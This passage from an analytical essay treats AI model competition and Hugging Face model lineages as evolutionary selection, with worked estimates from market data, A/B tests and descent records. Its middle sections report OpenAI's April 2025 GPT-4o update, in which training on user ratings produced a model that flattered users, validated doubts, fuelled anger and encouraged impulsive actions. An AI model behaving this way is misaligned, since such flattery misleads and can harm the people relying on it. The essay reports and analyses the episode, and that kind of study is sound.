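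One reason may be that a few firms do most of the spending. According to Kharazian, 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. If that means 850 of Ramp's 85,000 firms, the effective number of choosers is at most about 1,300. The true number is probably much lower, because spending is also uneven within the top 1%. Kharazian also describes these firms as highly correlated, since most are venture-backed companies in a few industries. If a dozen of them changed supplier in the same week, the spending share could move even if most customers' preferences stayed the same.

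### Which users stay

OpenRouter, which passes requests to many models, can follow individual accounts over time. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens from OpenRouter's records, mostly from the 13 months to November 2025. Closed models served about 70% of the tokens on average. The sample over-represents developers and excludes anyone who buys directly from a model's maker, runs a model locally or uses a company's internal system.

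Aubakirova and colleagues grouped each model's users by the month in which they first tried it and counted how many were active in later months. The groups that started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 and with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 each kept about 40% of their users into the fifth month. Users in groups that started later left much faster. For GPT-4o mini, only the group from its launch month, July 2024, stayed in large numbers.

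Aubakirova and colleagues attribute this to a "Glass Slipper" effect. The first model that can do some difficult job attracts people who need that job done. They build their software around it and have little reason to switch when another model can do the job too. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick lost their first-month users as quickly as later ones. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that people who try a model in its first month are heavy users who would stay with almost any model, but it does not show that the difference lay in what the models could do.

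Retention is only one part of fitness. If one model keeps 40% of a group of users for five months and another keeps 20%, the difference adds ln(2)/5, or 0.14 per month, to s among existing users. The second model can still overtake the first if it recruits new users quickly enough. Users who leave may also return. Some groups of DeepSeek users grew again after shrinking, as people who had stopped using the models came back.

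The retention figures also suggest that s will fall as a market matures, because the same difference in quality leads fewer users to switch once they have built software around one model. However, Kharazian, in *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, describes the cost of switching between the two companies' coding tools as minimal. The two claims may hold for different users.

### Revenue counted two ways

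Revenue seems a natural measure for closed models because it pays for the development of their successors, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's totals are not directly comparable. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) describes how the two companies count some sales differently when cloud providers resell their models. If a customer pays Microsoft $100 to use an OpenAI model and Microsoft passes on $20, for example, OpenAI can report either $100 or $20 as revenue. At the time, Anthropic expected annualized revenue of more than $65 billion and OpenAI expected more than $40 billion.

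Reports in September put OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $70 billion. In October, Axios' *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* explained that this figure counted partner sales in full, as Anthropic does. By OpenAI's usual method, it was about $50 billion. OpenAI was therefore ahead of Anthropic's $65 billion if partner sales were counted in full, but well behind it by OpenAI's usual method.

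The choice of method matters less for a growth rate, as long as the same method is used throughout. Sacra's *SOTA model nightclub hype cycle* estimated OpenAI's revenue in February 2026 at $25 billion, or about $35 billion with the sales through Microsoft's cloud counted in full. Revenue had doubled by September on either method, a growth rate of about 0.10 per month. Comparing February's $25 billion with September's $70 billion, which includes the Microsoft sales in full, would have given 0.15.

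Measuring each company's revenue by its own method throughout gives a rough s for the two. Sacra put revenue at $9 billion for Anthropic and $20 billion for OpenAI before the surge of 2026. If those were the levels at the end of 2025, s was about 0.16 per month in Anthropic's favour up to August. This estimate agrees with the sevenfold growth that Semafor's *OpenAI sales growth slows, unnerving investors ahead of planned IPO* (2026) reported for Anthropic. Over the same eight months, s was 0.11 when calculated from the share of firms paying. The extra growth in revenue came from customers spending more, which a count of paying firms does not measure.

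### What else moves a company's share

Price is the obvious candidate, but its effect is hard to isolate. Across the models on OpenRouter, a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5–0.7% more use. But the expensive models were mostly the better ones, and people paid more to get them, so comparing models of equal quality might show a much stronger effect, just as holding reputation constant can change the apparent effect of documentation.

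Bundling can raise a model's use without anyone choosing it. Aubakirova and colleagues saw the mix of tasks on xAI's models broaden abruptly in November 2025, when some consumer applications offered one of those models for free. Bundling can also hide use, because a firm whose office software includes an AI assistant may make no separate payment that Ramp could detect.

Defaults also strongly affect which models people use. Willison (2025) observes in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that many ChatGPT users stayed with GPT-4o for a year because it was preselected, although stronger models were in the menu. When GPT-5 arrived in August 2025 and began choosing the model for each request, use of reasoning models among subscribers to the $20 Plus plan rose from 7% to 24%, according to *GPT-4o is back in ChatGPT*. That is a shift of 1.43 in log-odds, larger than Anthropic's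 gain on OpenAI over the year to October 2026, which was 1.02 in the log-ratio of paying firms.

Computing supply limits what users can choose. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company offered GPT-4.5 only on its most expensive plan because the model used so many processors. When paying customers reach their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking, ChatGPT switches them to a smaller model that they cannot select, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* (2026) lists shortages of computing power among the threats to Anthropic's lead. Rules also affect demand. Kharazian, whom Сизов quotes, attributed weak demand for Anthropic's Fable 5 partly to its price and partly to requirements to store customers' data.

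Finally, companies retire versions. When OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, existing conversations continued automatically on GPT-5.3 or GPT-5.4. The newer versions gained all of GPT-5.1's users in a day, though none of those users had expressed a preference.

Economists have had the same difficulty with ordinary firms. If markets select for efficiency, more productive firms should grow faster. Economists can test this by regressing each firm's growth on its productivity relative to its industry. Alex Coad's *Testing the principle of 'growth of the fitter'* (2007) used profit rates instead and found that they predicted the later growth of French manufacturers very weakly. *Productivity, market selection, and corporate growth* (2015), by Giovanni Dosi and colleagues, found that productivity explained only about a fifth of the variation in growth among manufacturers in the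 United States and three European countries, and that recent changes in productivity mattered more than its level. These studies used data on thousands of firms and a direct measure of efficiency. With two or three AI companies, there is little hope of attributing a difference in growth to a particular trait of their models.

### A/B tests as selection estimates

In an A/B test, a company gives different versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the results. The groups see the same brand, price and menu, so any difference in success too large to be chance must come from the versions. If testers compare answers from two versions and prefer the new one 55% of the time, the log-odds in its favour are ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20 per choice. This is close to an ideal estimate of s, with one choice as the unit of time.

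The test shows that the version caused its own success, but not which of its traits were responsible. In August 2024, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o because experiments showed that users tended to prefer it. OpenAI wrote in the release notes that it could not say exactly how the new responses differed, and called measuring such differences an open research problem, so it was selecting on user preference without knowing what other traits it selected.

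The length of the test also matters. Users may enjoy a version for a few days and then tire of it or come to distrust it. In that case, a short test estimates the wrong s, however many people take part.

### The April 2025 update

After releasing GPT-4o in May 2024, OpenAI made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. For the next update, engineers built many candidate versions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, which describes how the company chose among them. OpenAI kept the handful of candidates with the highest scores for intelligence and safety and gave them to some users in an A/B test. A version that employees called HH was the clear winner, because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

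The flattery arose during training. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that this update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes give better ratings to answers that agree with them. Together with other changes, the new signal weakened the main one, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone.

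The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone tried HH before release and thought it felt off. Accounts differ on how clearly the team identified the problem. OpenAI writes that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some worried more about tone and style, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, though its rival Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The standard evaluations and the A/B test both looked good, and OpenAI gave those results more weight than the testers' impressions.

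OpenAI released the HH version of GPT‑4o to everyone on 24 and 25 April. Users soon complained about absurd praise, and the company acknowledged that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. On 27 April it changed the system prompt to reduce the effect. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

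The previous version, GG, dated from March and was also too flattering. Altman wrote at the time that the last couple of updates had made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying". OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Flattery therefore survived the rollback along with these improvements, much as a neutral gene can spread because it sits next to a useful one on a chromosome.

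### Selection on flattery at two stages

Users' liking for flattery had two effects before the public release. It changed the model during training, which belongs in the transmission term of the Price identity, and it helped decide which candidate survived the A/B test, which belongs in the selection term. An observer who compared GG with HH would see the sum of the two effects. OpenAI put more weight on training in its explanation, and the A/B test may have added little if all the candidates were about equally flattering.

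After the release, the firm selected in the opposite direction. Suppose, with invented scores, that a flattery test from 0 to 1 gives GG 0.30, HH 0.60, and the other three candidates 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40. The mean of all five is 0.36. When users' preferences put HH first, the selection differential is 0.60 − 0.36 = 0.24. When the firm replaces HH with GG, the score of the surviving version falls by 0.30. The net differential is −0.06, so someone who knew only the candidates and the final survivor would infer weak selection against flattery and miss the two strong effects, as with the strict and permissive models.

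Calling the first stage "users" and the second "the firm" is a simplification, because the firm designed the test, decided which results counted and approved HH, while users provided much of the pressure to withdraw it. The people who complained in public may have differed from the average tester, or they may have reacted to something that takes longer to notice than a test allows.

No one outside OpenAI can calculate the real differential, because the company did not publish the necessary quantities:

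| Quantity needed | What is public |
|---|---|
| Flattery score of every candidate, and of GG | Nothing |
| Number of candidates | "Many", then a handful |
| HH's advantage in preference and daily return | Only that it had one |
| Size and length of the A/B test | "A small number" of users |
| Use of ChatGPT while HH was public, compared with GG | Nothing |

The candidates may not have been scored for flattery in April 2025, but anyone with the stored versions could score them later. The scores would show whether the winner, HH, was more flattering than the versions it beat. They would not be enough to estimate the selection gradient on flattery, because HH also differed from the others in memory and other respects.

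The episode also changed the conditions for later selection. OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and said that behavioural problems could now block a launch even when A/B results looked good. It has also acted quickly on a different measured problem. In June 2025 it withdrew an update to o4-mini in less than a week, after automated monitoring detected an increase in responses flagged by its content filters. If the new sycophancy tests work, a flattering candidate should fail before users see it, and the s estimated from the April test would be a poor guide to the next test.

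### GPT-4o's return and retirement

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without a transition period. GPT-5 was less validating and pushed back more against delusional thinking, and many users complained that it was colder. The next day Altman announced that GPT-4o would return for paying subscribers and that OpenAI would decide how long to keep it based on usage. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reported that by 12 August it was back in the menu by default for all paying users.

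On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day. This is the only usage figure OpenAI published for GPT-4o after its return, and it understates how much people liked the model because most ChatGPT users had free accounts and could not select it. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could select it. Paying users also had to choose it over a newer default.

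A single figure also isn't enough to estimate how fast GPT-4o's share fell. If the share was 1% just after the model's return, s was about −0.42 per month until the announcement, and if it was 5%, s was about −0.72. OpenAI must have data on the share over time, since Altman had promised to watch it. Those data would be unusually clean because one version was competing with its successors under the same brand and at the same price, although OpenAI kept updating the successors.

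The campaign to bring back GPT-4o is weaker evidence of selection for flattery than it first appears. Subscribers told OpenAI that they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth and needed time to move creative work to another model. Warmth and flattery probably go together, but a model can be friendly and still disagree. Willison quotes a user who relied on GPT-4o for creative collaboration, emotional nuance and roleplay, and to whom GPT-5's strength in coding did not matter.

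Users' preference for GPT-4o affected later models even as its share fell to almost nothing. OpenAI says feedback from these users directly shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The company also had a commercial reason to listen. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model was not connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Selection by users thus continued through OpenAI's decisions about what to build next, which usage shares do not measure.

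Researchers could give GPT-4o and its successors the same behavioural tests to find out how much of its warmth or flattery the newer models acquired. This did not depend on OpenAI's cooperation, because the January announcement left GPT-4o available to outside developers.

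## Inheritance in Hugging Face family trees

Heritability is a slope across many parents and their offspring. Testing GPT-4o and its successors would give only one source and a handful of later models, but Hugging Face, the largest public collection of AI models, has hundreds of thousands of parent-offspring pairs. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected records of 1.86 million models on the site and measured how closely derivatives resemble the models they came from.

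They identify a model's parent from the tag in which the uploader names it, as Lambert and Brand did when counting derivatives. IBM's granite-3.1, for example, has 146 recorded descendants over five generations. Developers made eighteen of these directly from IBM's model, five by fine-tuning and thirteen by compression. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, have derivatives of their own.

For every model, Hugging Face also stores metadata, a short structured text that lists details such as the licence, task, languages and software library. Laufer and colleagues treat this text as the model's DNA. About two thirds of the models also have a page of documentation called a model card.

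### How often the labels change

Laufer and colleagues define the mutation rate on the link from parent i to child j as

m(i, j) = 1 − |tᵢ ∩ tⱼ| / |tᵢ ∪ tⱼ|

Here tᵢ and tⱼ are the sets of labels that the two models have in some category, and the bars denote the number of labels in a set. If a parent lists English, French and German and its child lists French, German and Spanish, they share two of the four languages listed between them, so m is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. A model has only one licence and one task, so for these m is 0 when parent and child agree and 1 when they differ. The overall rate is the average of m over all links.

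Licences changed on 14.98% of 320,065 links, and tasks changed on 23%. The changes ran mostly one way. Among the 20 most common licences, Laufer and colleagues found 140 pairs with a prevailing direction of change, and a single ordering of the licences agreed with 132 of them. Because the ordering was chosen to fit the data, it would match more than half of the pairs even if the directions were random, but it would be very unlikely to match 94%.

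Most licences at the start of the ordering are restrictive ones that companies write for their own models, such as Google's Gemma licence. Most at the end are permissive or require derivatives to stay open. The Gemma licence requires anyone who distributes a derivative to pass on the same terms, yet when a Gemma derivative has a different licence, it is most often the permissive Apache 2.0 or MIT licence. According to the conference abstract of *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, such changes often break the original terms. Laufer and colleagues suggest that a preference for openness outweighs the fear of legal action. Some uploaders may also have picked a familiar licence without reading the original.

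Languages changed mostly towards English. Laufer and colleagues call these one-way tendencies "drifts", but they are transmission bias, not random drift.

Selection favours permissive licences if models with those licences have more derivatives than other models, whatever licences the derivatives carry. Counting licence changes between parents and their derivatives cannot show this. For model card length, published averages allow rough estimates of both selection and transmission. A derivative's card is about 5,000 characters shorter than its parent's and about half as long, so parents' cards average roughly 10,000 characters and derivatives' cards roughly 5,000. The average over all cards is 3,576. An average over parent–derivative links counts each parent once per derivative, as the Price identity does. Developers therefore build on models with longer cards than average (a selection term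 of about 10,000 − 3,600 = 6,400 characters) and write shorter cards themselves (a transmission term of about −5,000).

These two figures are fragile because a few very long cards raise the averages. The longest has 18 million characters, while the median length is 2,073. The positive selection term may also reflect the reputation of the companies that write long cards.

### Why siblings resemble each other more than their parent

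Laufer and colleagues found that fine-tuned models resemble their siblings more than their parent. This held for all three of their similarity measures, on both metadata and model cards. If children copied their parent with occasional random errors, the opposite would be true. With an error rate of 15%, a child would agree with its parent 85% of the time but with a sibling only about 72% of the time, because either sibling could have changed.

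The proposed explanation for siblings being more alike than parent and child is that siblings change in the same direction. This is right, but it requires more change than the licence figures suggest. Suppose a fraction u of a parent's children switch to the same new label. Two siblings then agree with probability (1 − u)² + u², while parent and child agree with probability 1 − u. Siblings agree more often only if u is above one half. At u = 0.15, siblings would agree 74.5% of the time and parent and child 85%. Either some labels change in most children, or the changes are concentrated in certain families. If every derivative in 15% of equally large families switched to the same licence and no others did, siblings would always agree.

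By design, nearly every child differs from its parent in at least one entry, because it carries a tag with the parent's name that the parent lacks. Siblings share this tag, so it made them more alike unless Laufer and colleagues removed it before comparing the texts. Their preferred measure would amplify the effect, because it gives extra weight to rare terms and the name of a particular parent is usually rare.

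Upload tools have a similar effect. About 30% of derivatives' model cards contain a phrase such as "automatically generated", and two people who use the same program to fine-tune a model will get nearly the same card. The agreement between the six measures is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because the same tools write much of the text that all six compare.

Large families also dominate the result. A parent with 500 fine-tunes contributes 500 parent-child links but 124,750 pairs of siblings. The data contain 191,072 fine-tuning links and almost 120 million sibling pairs, so the average sibling pair comes from a very large family.

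### Why an 85% match is not a heritability of 0.85

Similarity and heritability respond differently to a change that all offspring share. The invented example below has three parent models, with model cards of 6,000, 10,000 and 14,000 characters, and three ways their derivatives' cards might be produced.

| How the derivative gets its card | Parent with 6,000 | Parent with 10,000 | Parent with 14,000 | Slope |
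|---|---|---|---|---|
| The uploader cuts 5,000 characters | 1,000 | 5,000 | 9,000 | 1 |
| The uploader keeps half | 3,000 | 5,000 | 7,000 | 0.5 |
| A tool writes the same card for everyone | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 |

In all three rows, the average card length falls from 10,000 characters for parents to 5,000 for derivatives, so the rows fit the published averages equally well. If every uploader cuts the same amount, heritability is 1, even though no derivative's card matches its parent's. If a tool writes every card, siblings have identical cards but heritability is 0.

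Tools can also create a parent-offspring slope where there is no inheritance. If people who fine-tune Llama use one program and people who fine-tune Qwen use another, derivatives will differ by family even though the parents' cards had no influence on them. The correlation between siblings can help detect this. If siblings are alike only because of what they inherited, and parents and offspring vary about equally, this correlation should not exceed the parent-offspring slope. A slope of 0.3 with a sibling correlation of 0.6 would suggest a shared tool, uploader or date.

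Parent and child have the same licence on about 85% of links, but they could match this often without any inheritance. If 92% of parents and 92% of children had an Apache licence, and each child's licence were independent of its parent's, both would have Apache in 0.92² = 84.6% of cases and both would have something else in 0.6%. They would then match about 85% of the time.

The usual correction compares the observed match with the match expected by chance:

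corrected match = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

Chance agreement is the probability that a randomly chosen parent and a randomly chosen child have the same licence. As a hypothetical example, if it were 40%, the corrected match would be (0.85 − 0.40)/0.60 = 0.75, and if it were 70%, the corrected match would be 0.50. Apache and MIT together make up most of the reported licences, so the true chance agreement is far from zero.

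Even a corrected match is not a heritability. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (Cebrian, 2026) provides an example, using the same public dataset to track the label for vision-language models, which work with both images and text.

| Parent's label | Fine-tuned derivatives | Of these, labelled vision-language | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-language | 1,526 | 1,005 | 65.9% |
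| Text generation | 22,928 | 50 | 0.2% |

The slope for this label is the difference between the two shares, 0.66. Parent and child have the same vision-language status in 97.7% of these links, mainly because most of the models are not vision-language models. Corrected for chance, the agreement is 0.77. Of these three figures, only the slope belongs in the breeder's equation.

The slope is less certain than one would expect from 24,454 links. The three most popular parents account for 48.9% of the links between vision-language models, and the document reader Donut alone accounts for 28.2%. Calculated from Cebrian's published shares, the effective number of parents is only about eight. A habit shared by the people who fine-tune Donut could therefore shift the estimate.

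The example also shows that heritability may explain little about how a trait spreads. When each parent is counted once per derivative, 6.2% of the parents in the table were vision-language models, compared with 4.3% of the derivatives. Fine-tuning should therefore have made the label rarer, but the label spread rapidly in 2024 and 2025. About 60% of vision-language models have no recorded parent, so most entered as newcomers, although some of these surely have parents that nobody recorded. The breeder's equation has no term for newcomers.

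Laufer and colleagues have published their dataset, so anyone could make the same table for each licence, task and language. Separate tables for each month and software library would be best, because otherwise a change in Hugging Face's upload form could look like inheritance. Researchers could also use the dataset to estimate slopes for numerical traits such as card length, compare three or four generations, and calculate selection differentials from the number of derivatives. But the dataset is a single snapshot, so it doesn't record what a parent's label was when someone built on the model.

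### Declared labels and actual behaviour

All of these traits are labels that uploaders or their software give a model. Changing the licence doesn't change the weights, and a derivative whose uploader lists only English may still answer in French if its parent could. The slope of 0.66 measures how often a label persists, not whether derivatives are as honest or as cautious as their parents. Researchers have to test that by experiment.

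Configuration files are somewhat closer to the model itself, because software needs them to load the weights. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) compares these files between parent and child models on Hugging Face to find which settings change when someone adapts a model. But the files only describe how a model is built, so two models with identical settings can have very different values.

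### The opportunity for selection

Even without any trait data, the number of derivatives per model puts a limit on selection. The geneticist James Crow proposed the relevant quantity in 1958, now called the opportunity for selection:

I = V/w̄²

V is the variance in the number of offspring and w̄ is the mean. If every model has the same number of derivatives, I is zero and selection cannot act on any trait.

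The limit follows from the Price identity. The selection differential S is Cov(w, z)/w̄, and a covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so S cannot exceed √I standard deviations of the trait. If I is 4, selection can move the mean of the selected parents by at most two standard deviations. If the trait's correlation with success is 0.1, selection moves the mean by 0.2 standard deviations.

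A high I does not show that selection occurred. If developers chose parents at random and each model had one derivative on average, chance alone would produce an I of about 1.

I is also very hard to estimate on Hugging Face. In *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026) built a network of 685,139 models and 682,785 links from February 2026 records, so the mean is almost exactly one derivative per model. Among models with at least five derivatives, the number of models with x derivatives falls roughly as x^(−1.92). A distribution that falls this slowly has no finite variance, so each larger sample tends to include a family big enough to raise the estimate of I again.

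The problem is easier to see when I is written as n/nₑ − 1, where n is the number of models and nₑ is the effective number of parents, calculated by the same formula as the effective number of choosers behind a download count. If 999 models average half a derivative each, assigned at random, I is about 2. Adding a single model with 500 derivatives raises it to about 250. In a network as large as the one on Hugging Face, one model with 5% of all derivatives would push I above 1,700. The theoretical limit on how far selection could move a trait would then be 41 standard deviations, which is too high to rule out any realistic change.

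When one family is that large, its founder's traits all spread together, whether or not any of them attracted developers. The total number of derivatives also favours older models, which have had more time to collect them. Counting only derivatives made within a fixed period after release would correct for age, but not for giant families.

Wei and colleagues use a 90-day period for a related measure. For each model that has both a parent and derivatives, they count the later models that build on it but not its parent (X), on both (Y), and on the parent but not it (Z). Their index, (X − Z)/(X + Y + Z), ranges from −1 to 1. It averages −0.53 across 29,286 models, so developers mostly go back to the parent. The index penalizes derivatives of famous models, since such a derivative has to attract as many developers as its parent to reach zero.

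Most recorded lineages are short. In Laufer and colleagues' data, only 21% of fine-tunes have a recorded grandparent and 6% have a great-grandparent, although a few lineages reach nearly 40 generations. Selection builds up small changes over many generations, but most of these families have had only one generation.

### Unrecorded parents, merges and model sizes

Most models on Hugging Face lack a usable record of descent. In *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024) analysed more than 800,000 models and found that about 60% had no card or a card with no useful information about ancestry. From a manual check of 500 cards, they estimated that fewer than half of the other 40% or so named the actual parent. Those that didn't often named only the original base model. In newer data from Wei and colleagues, 29% of 2.56 million models have a recorded parent, though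 many of the others may not have a parent at all.

Naming the base model instead of the parent skips a generation and lowers the slope. If each generation passes on 0.4 of a difference, grandchildren retain 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so a researcher who mistook grandparents for parents would report a heritability of 0.16 instead of 0.4.

The links are also not missing at random. Some tools fill in the parent's name automatically, so the recorded links probably over-represent people who use them. If the same tools also fill in the licence or write the model card, recorded families will look more alike than unrecorded ones.

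Merged models have several parents. Wei and colleagues' network contains 14,455 of them, about 2% of its models. Laufer and colleagues left them out of their similarity analysis so that each model would have at most one parent. Merges are few, but they matter because they join families that would otherwise be separate. The largest connected group in Wei and colleagues' network holds 43.7% of all models and has about 24,500 more links than it would if every model had a single parent.

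Regressing a model's score on the weighted average of its parents' scores is reasonable when the model was made by averaging two sets of weights. It makes less sense for Nvidia's Eagle2.5-8B, which Wei and colleagues list as a merge. Its parents include a Google model that processes images and a Qwen model that processes text. Any skill at recognising objects probably comes more from the image model, so the right weighting of the parents' scores depends on the trait.

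Different sizes of one model cause the opposite error, because companies usually release each size as a separate base model. In Laufer and colleagues' data, Qwen1.5-0.5B and Qwen1.5-1.8B therefore appear unrelated, although the same team trained both. A regression that counts them as two independent parents will understate its uncertainty. The records also omit what went into a base model. *Model Maps* (2026) reconstructs this by hand from technical reports for 15 model families, including the datasets and other models their developers used, but this method is too slow for millions of models.

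### Inferring descent from weights and outputs

When nobody recorded a model's parent, it may be possible to infer it from the weights, as Horwitz and colleagues do. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so they first group models whose weights are close together and then look for the closest pairs within each group. Distance doesn't show which of two models came first, so they also use kurtosis, a statistic that rises with the number of extreme values. In their tests, kurtosis rose during general training and fell during fine-tuning, so when one model was fine-tuned from another, the one with more extreme weights is probably the parent. An algorithm then finds the tree that best fits the distances and kurtosis.

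The method requires as input the number of separate families and whether each model comes from general training or fine-tuning. It assigns only one parent to each model. However, Horwitz and colleagues correctly identified both parents of every merge by comparing weights in a small experiment on models made by weight averaging. Most of their tests used image classifiers that they had fine-tuned themselves, which are tidier than a public collection.

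Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, do without the weights. They feed a model a fixed text and record how probable it makes each next token. Fine-tuning on a task raises the probability of that task's examples, and later descendants keep part of the increase. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a base model on mathematics and then fine-tunes the result on translation. The final model differs from its parent mainly on translation, but from the base model on both tasks. Compared with a sibling that learned summarising, it does better on translation and worse on summaries. The score for a candidate parent is

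s = δ₁ − max(δ₂, |δ_min|)

where δ₁ and δ₂ are the largest and second-largest gains on any task relative to the candidate, and δ_min is the lowest value, which is negative if there was a loss. (This s is not a selection coefficient.) The true parent should score highest, because only there does a single task account for the whole difference. Ogawa and colleagues then choose the tree with the highest total score.

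The method assumes that the collection includes every intermediate model, that the base model and the list of possible tasks are known, and that no models were merged. The first assumption is often false on Hugging Face, since developers delete models or never upload them. If a model's true parent is missing, the method still selects one of the available models as the parent.

In *LLM DNA*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) inferred which models are related using only the models' answers. They gave 600 prompts to each of 305 models, used another model to turn the answers into numbers that represent their meaning, and compressed these into a list of 128 numbers per model. Related models should have similar lists. A classifier learned to separate 83 pairs of models with a recorded relationship from 83 random pairs.

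| Study | What it requires | What it infers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horwitz and colleagues | Weights | The parent | 0.83–1.00 on four test collections, 0.79 on a deeper tree |
| Ogawa and colleagues | Probabilities for given texts | The parent | 0.74 with the original training examples, 0.56 with similar ones |
| *LLM DNA* | Answers | Whether two models are related | 0.92–0.93, or 0.83–0.87 when all models split text into tokens the same way |

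The accuracies are not comparable, because random guessing would score 0.5 on the pairs in *LLM DNA*, while always naming the base model as the parent would score 0.32 on Ogawa and colleagues' trees. Those 25 trees are also small, with seven or nine models each. On the trees grown from Llama-3.1-8B, Ogawa and colleagues' method scored 0.23 without the training examples, which is worse than always naming the base model. Distances between weights recovered every link in the same trees, but not which model was the parent. Weights are therefore the better evidence for open-weight models.

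The classifier in *LLM DNA* would also produce many false alarms in a real search, because few of the 46,360 possible pairs among its 305 models are parent and child. The published scores imply that it wrongly flags about 11% of unrelated pairs, or roughly 5,000 pairs, compared with about 80 recorded relationships. A stricter threshold would reduce the number, and *LLM DNA* argues in an appendix that many apparent errors are real relationships missing from the records. Several of its examples pair different generations or sizes of Qwen, which are certainly related in some sense. Others, such as a Falcon model from the United Arab Emirates paired with a Qwen model for programming, are hard to accept as cases of inherited weights.

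Shared training data, distillation or a mistake could explain such a pair. Distillation copies no weights, so comparing weights will not reveal the teacher. Comparing answers might, but *LLM DNA* gives little evidence that it does. Its related pairs came from Hugging Face's records, so its accuracy figures do not measure success at finding teachers. In its map of the models, Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on its own model's outputs sit near other Qwen models. They resemble the source of their weights, and their position would not identify the teacher. Ogawa and colleagues' approach might detect a student trained on a known set of the teacher's answers, but they tested only fine-tuning.

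The distances in *LLM DNA* are also a poor measure of how much evolution has taken place. When Wu, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on ten mathematics problems, it moved 0.69 units from the original. Fine-tuning it on ten thousand problems moved it only 0.80 units. A long branch in a tree built from such distances may therefore represent one brief round of training.

### What wrong parents do to a heritability estimate

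If a method assigns wrong parents at random, the wrong pairs have no systematic resemblance and pull the slope towards zero. With a true heritability of 0.4 and 74% of parents correct, the expected estimate is 0.74 × 0.4 = 0.30. With 56% correct, it is 0.22. In practice, the wrong parent is usually a close relative of the child, such as a grandparent or sibling, so the slope should shrink less. Mistaking a sibling for the parent can make the slope too high if both siblings came from the same upload tool.

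Inferring parents from behaviour can bias heritability estimates upwards. If each model's parent is taken to be the model with the most similar answers, cautious models will tend to be matched with cautious parents, because caution affects the answers. The parent-offspring slope for caution will then be positive even if no model inherited its caution. Inferring parents from weights avoids most of this circularity.

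Researchers could measure the remaining error on models whose parents are well documented. They would estimate the slope with the correct parents, then replace 10%, 20% and 30% of them with the kinds of relatives that the method tends to mistake for parents, and measure how much the slope changes. They could then use those changes to correct a slope estimated from inferred parents, provided that the documented families resemble the undocumented ones.

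## Transmission of traits through distillation and fine-tuning

Most records of descent name one parent for each model, but a distilled model can have two. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B by fine-tuning the weights of Qwen2.5-32B on answers from its own, much larger model, DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model is in DeepSeek's account on Hugging Face, where a label identifies its architecture as Qwen's. Lambert and Brand report that it had 24.7 million downloads by May 2026.

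### Dividing the credit between two sources

In a hypothetical example, developers make 300 derivatives of other Qwen models and 100 of other DeepSeek models in each of two quarters, while derivatives of the distilled model rise from 100 to 300.

| Who gets credit for the distilled model's derivatives | Qwen : DeepSeek, first quarter | Qwen : DeepSeek, second quarter | s per quarter, Qwen against DeepSeek |
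|---|---|---|---|
| The source of the weights | 400 : 100 | 600 : 100 | 0.41 |
| Each source gets half | 350 : 150 | 450 : 250 | −0.26 |
| The source of the training answers | 300 : 200 | 300 : 400 | −0.69 |

The attribution rule affects which family appears to be winning. Crediting the publisher gives the same result as the last row here, but not in every case. OpenThoughts, a separate group, made *OpenThinker-32B* by fine-tuning a Qwen model on 114,000 examples distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so the publisher rule would credit neither Qwen nor DeepSeek. Lambert and Brand instead follow the tag that names the immediate parent. Under their rule, OpenThinker-32B would count towards Qwen and a fine-tune of DeepSeek's distilled model would count towards DeepSeek, although both have Qwen weights and the same teacher, DeepSeek-R1.

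Heritability has a similar problem. With one parent it is a single slope, but a distilled model needs two:

offspring's score = a + b₁ × (score of the weights' source) + b₂ × (score of the teacher) + error

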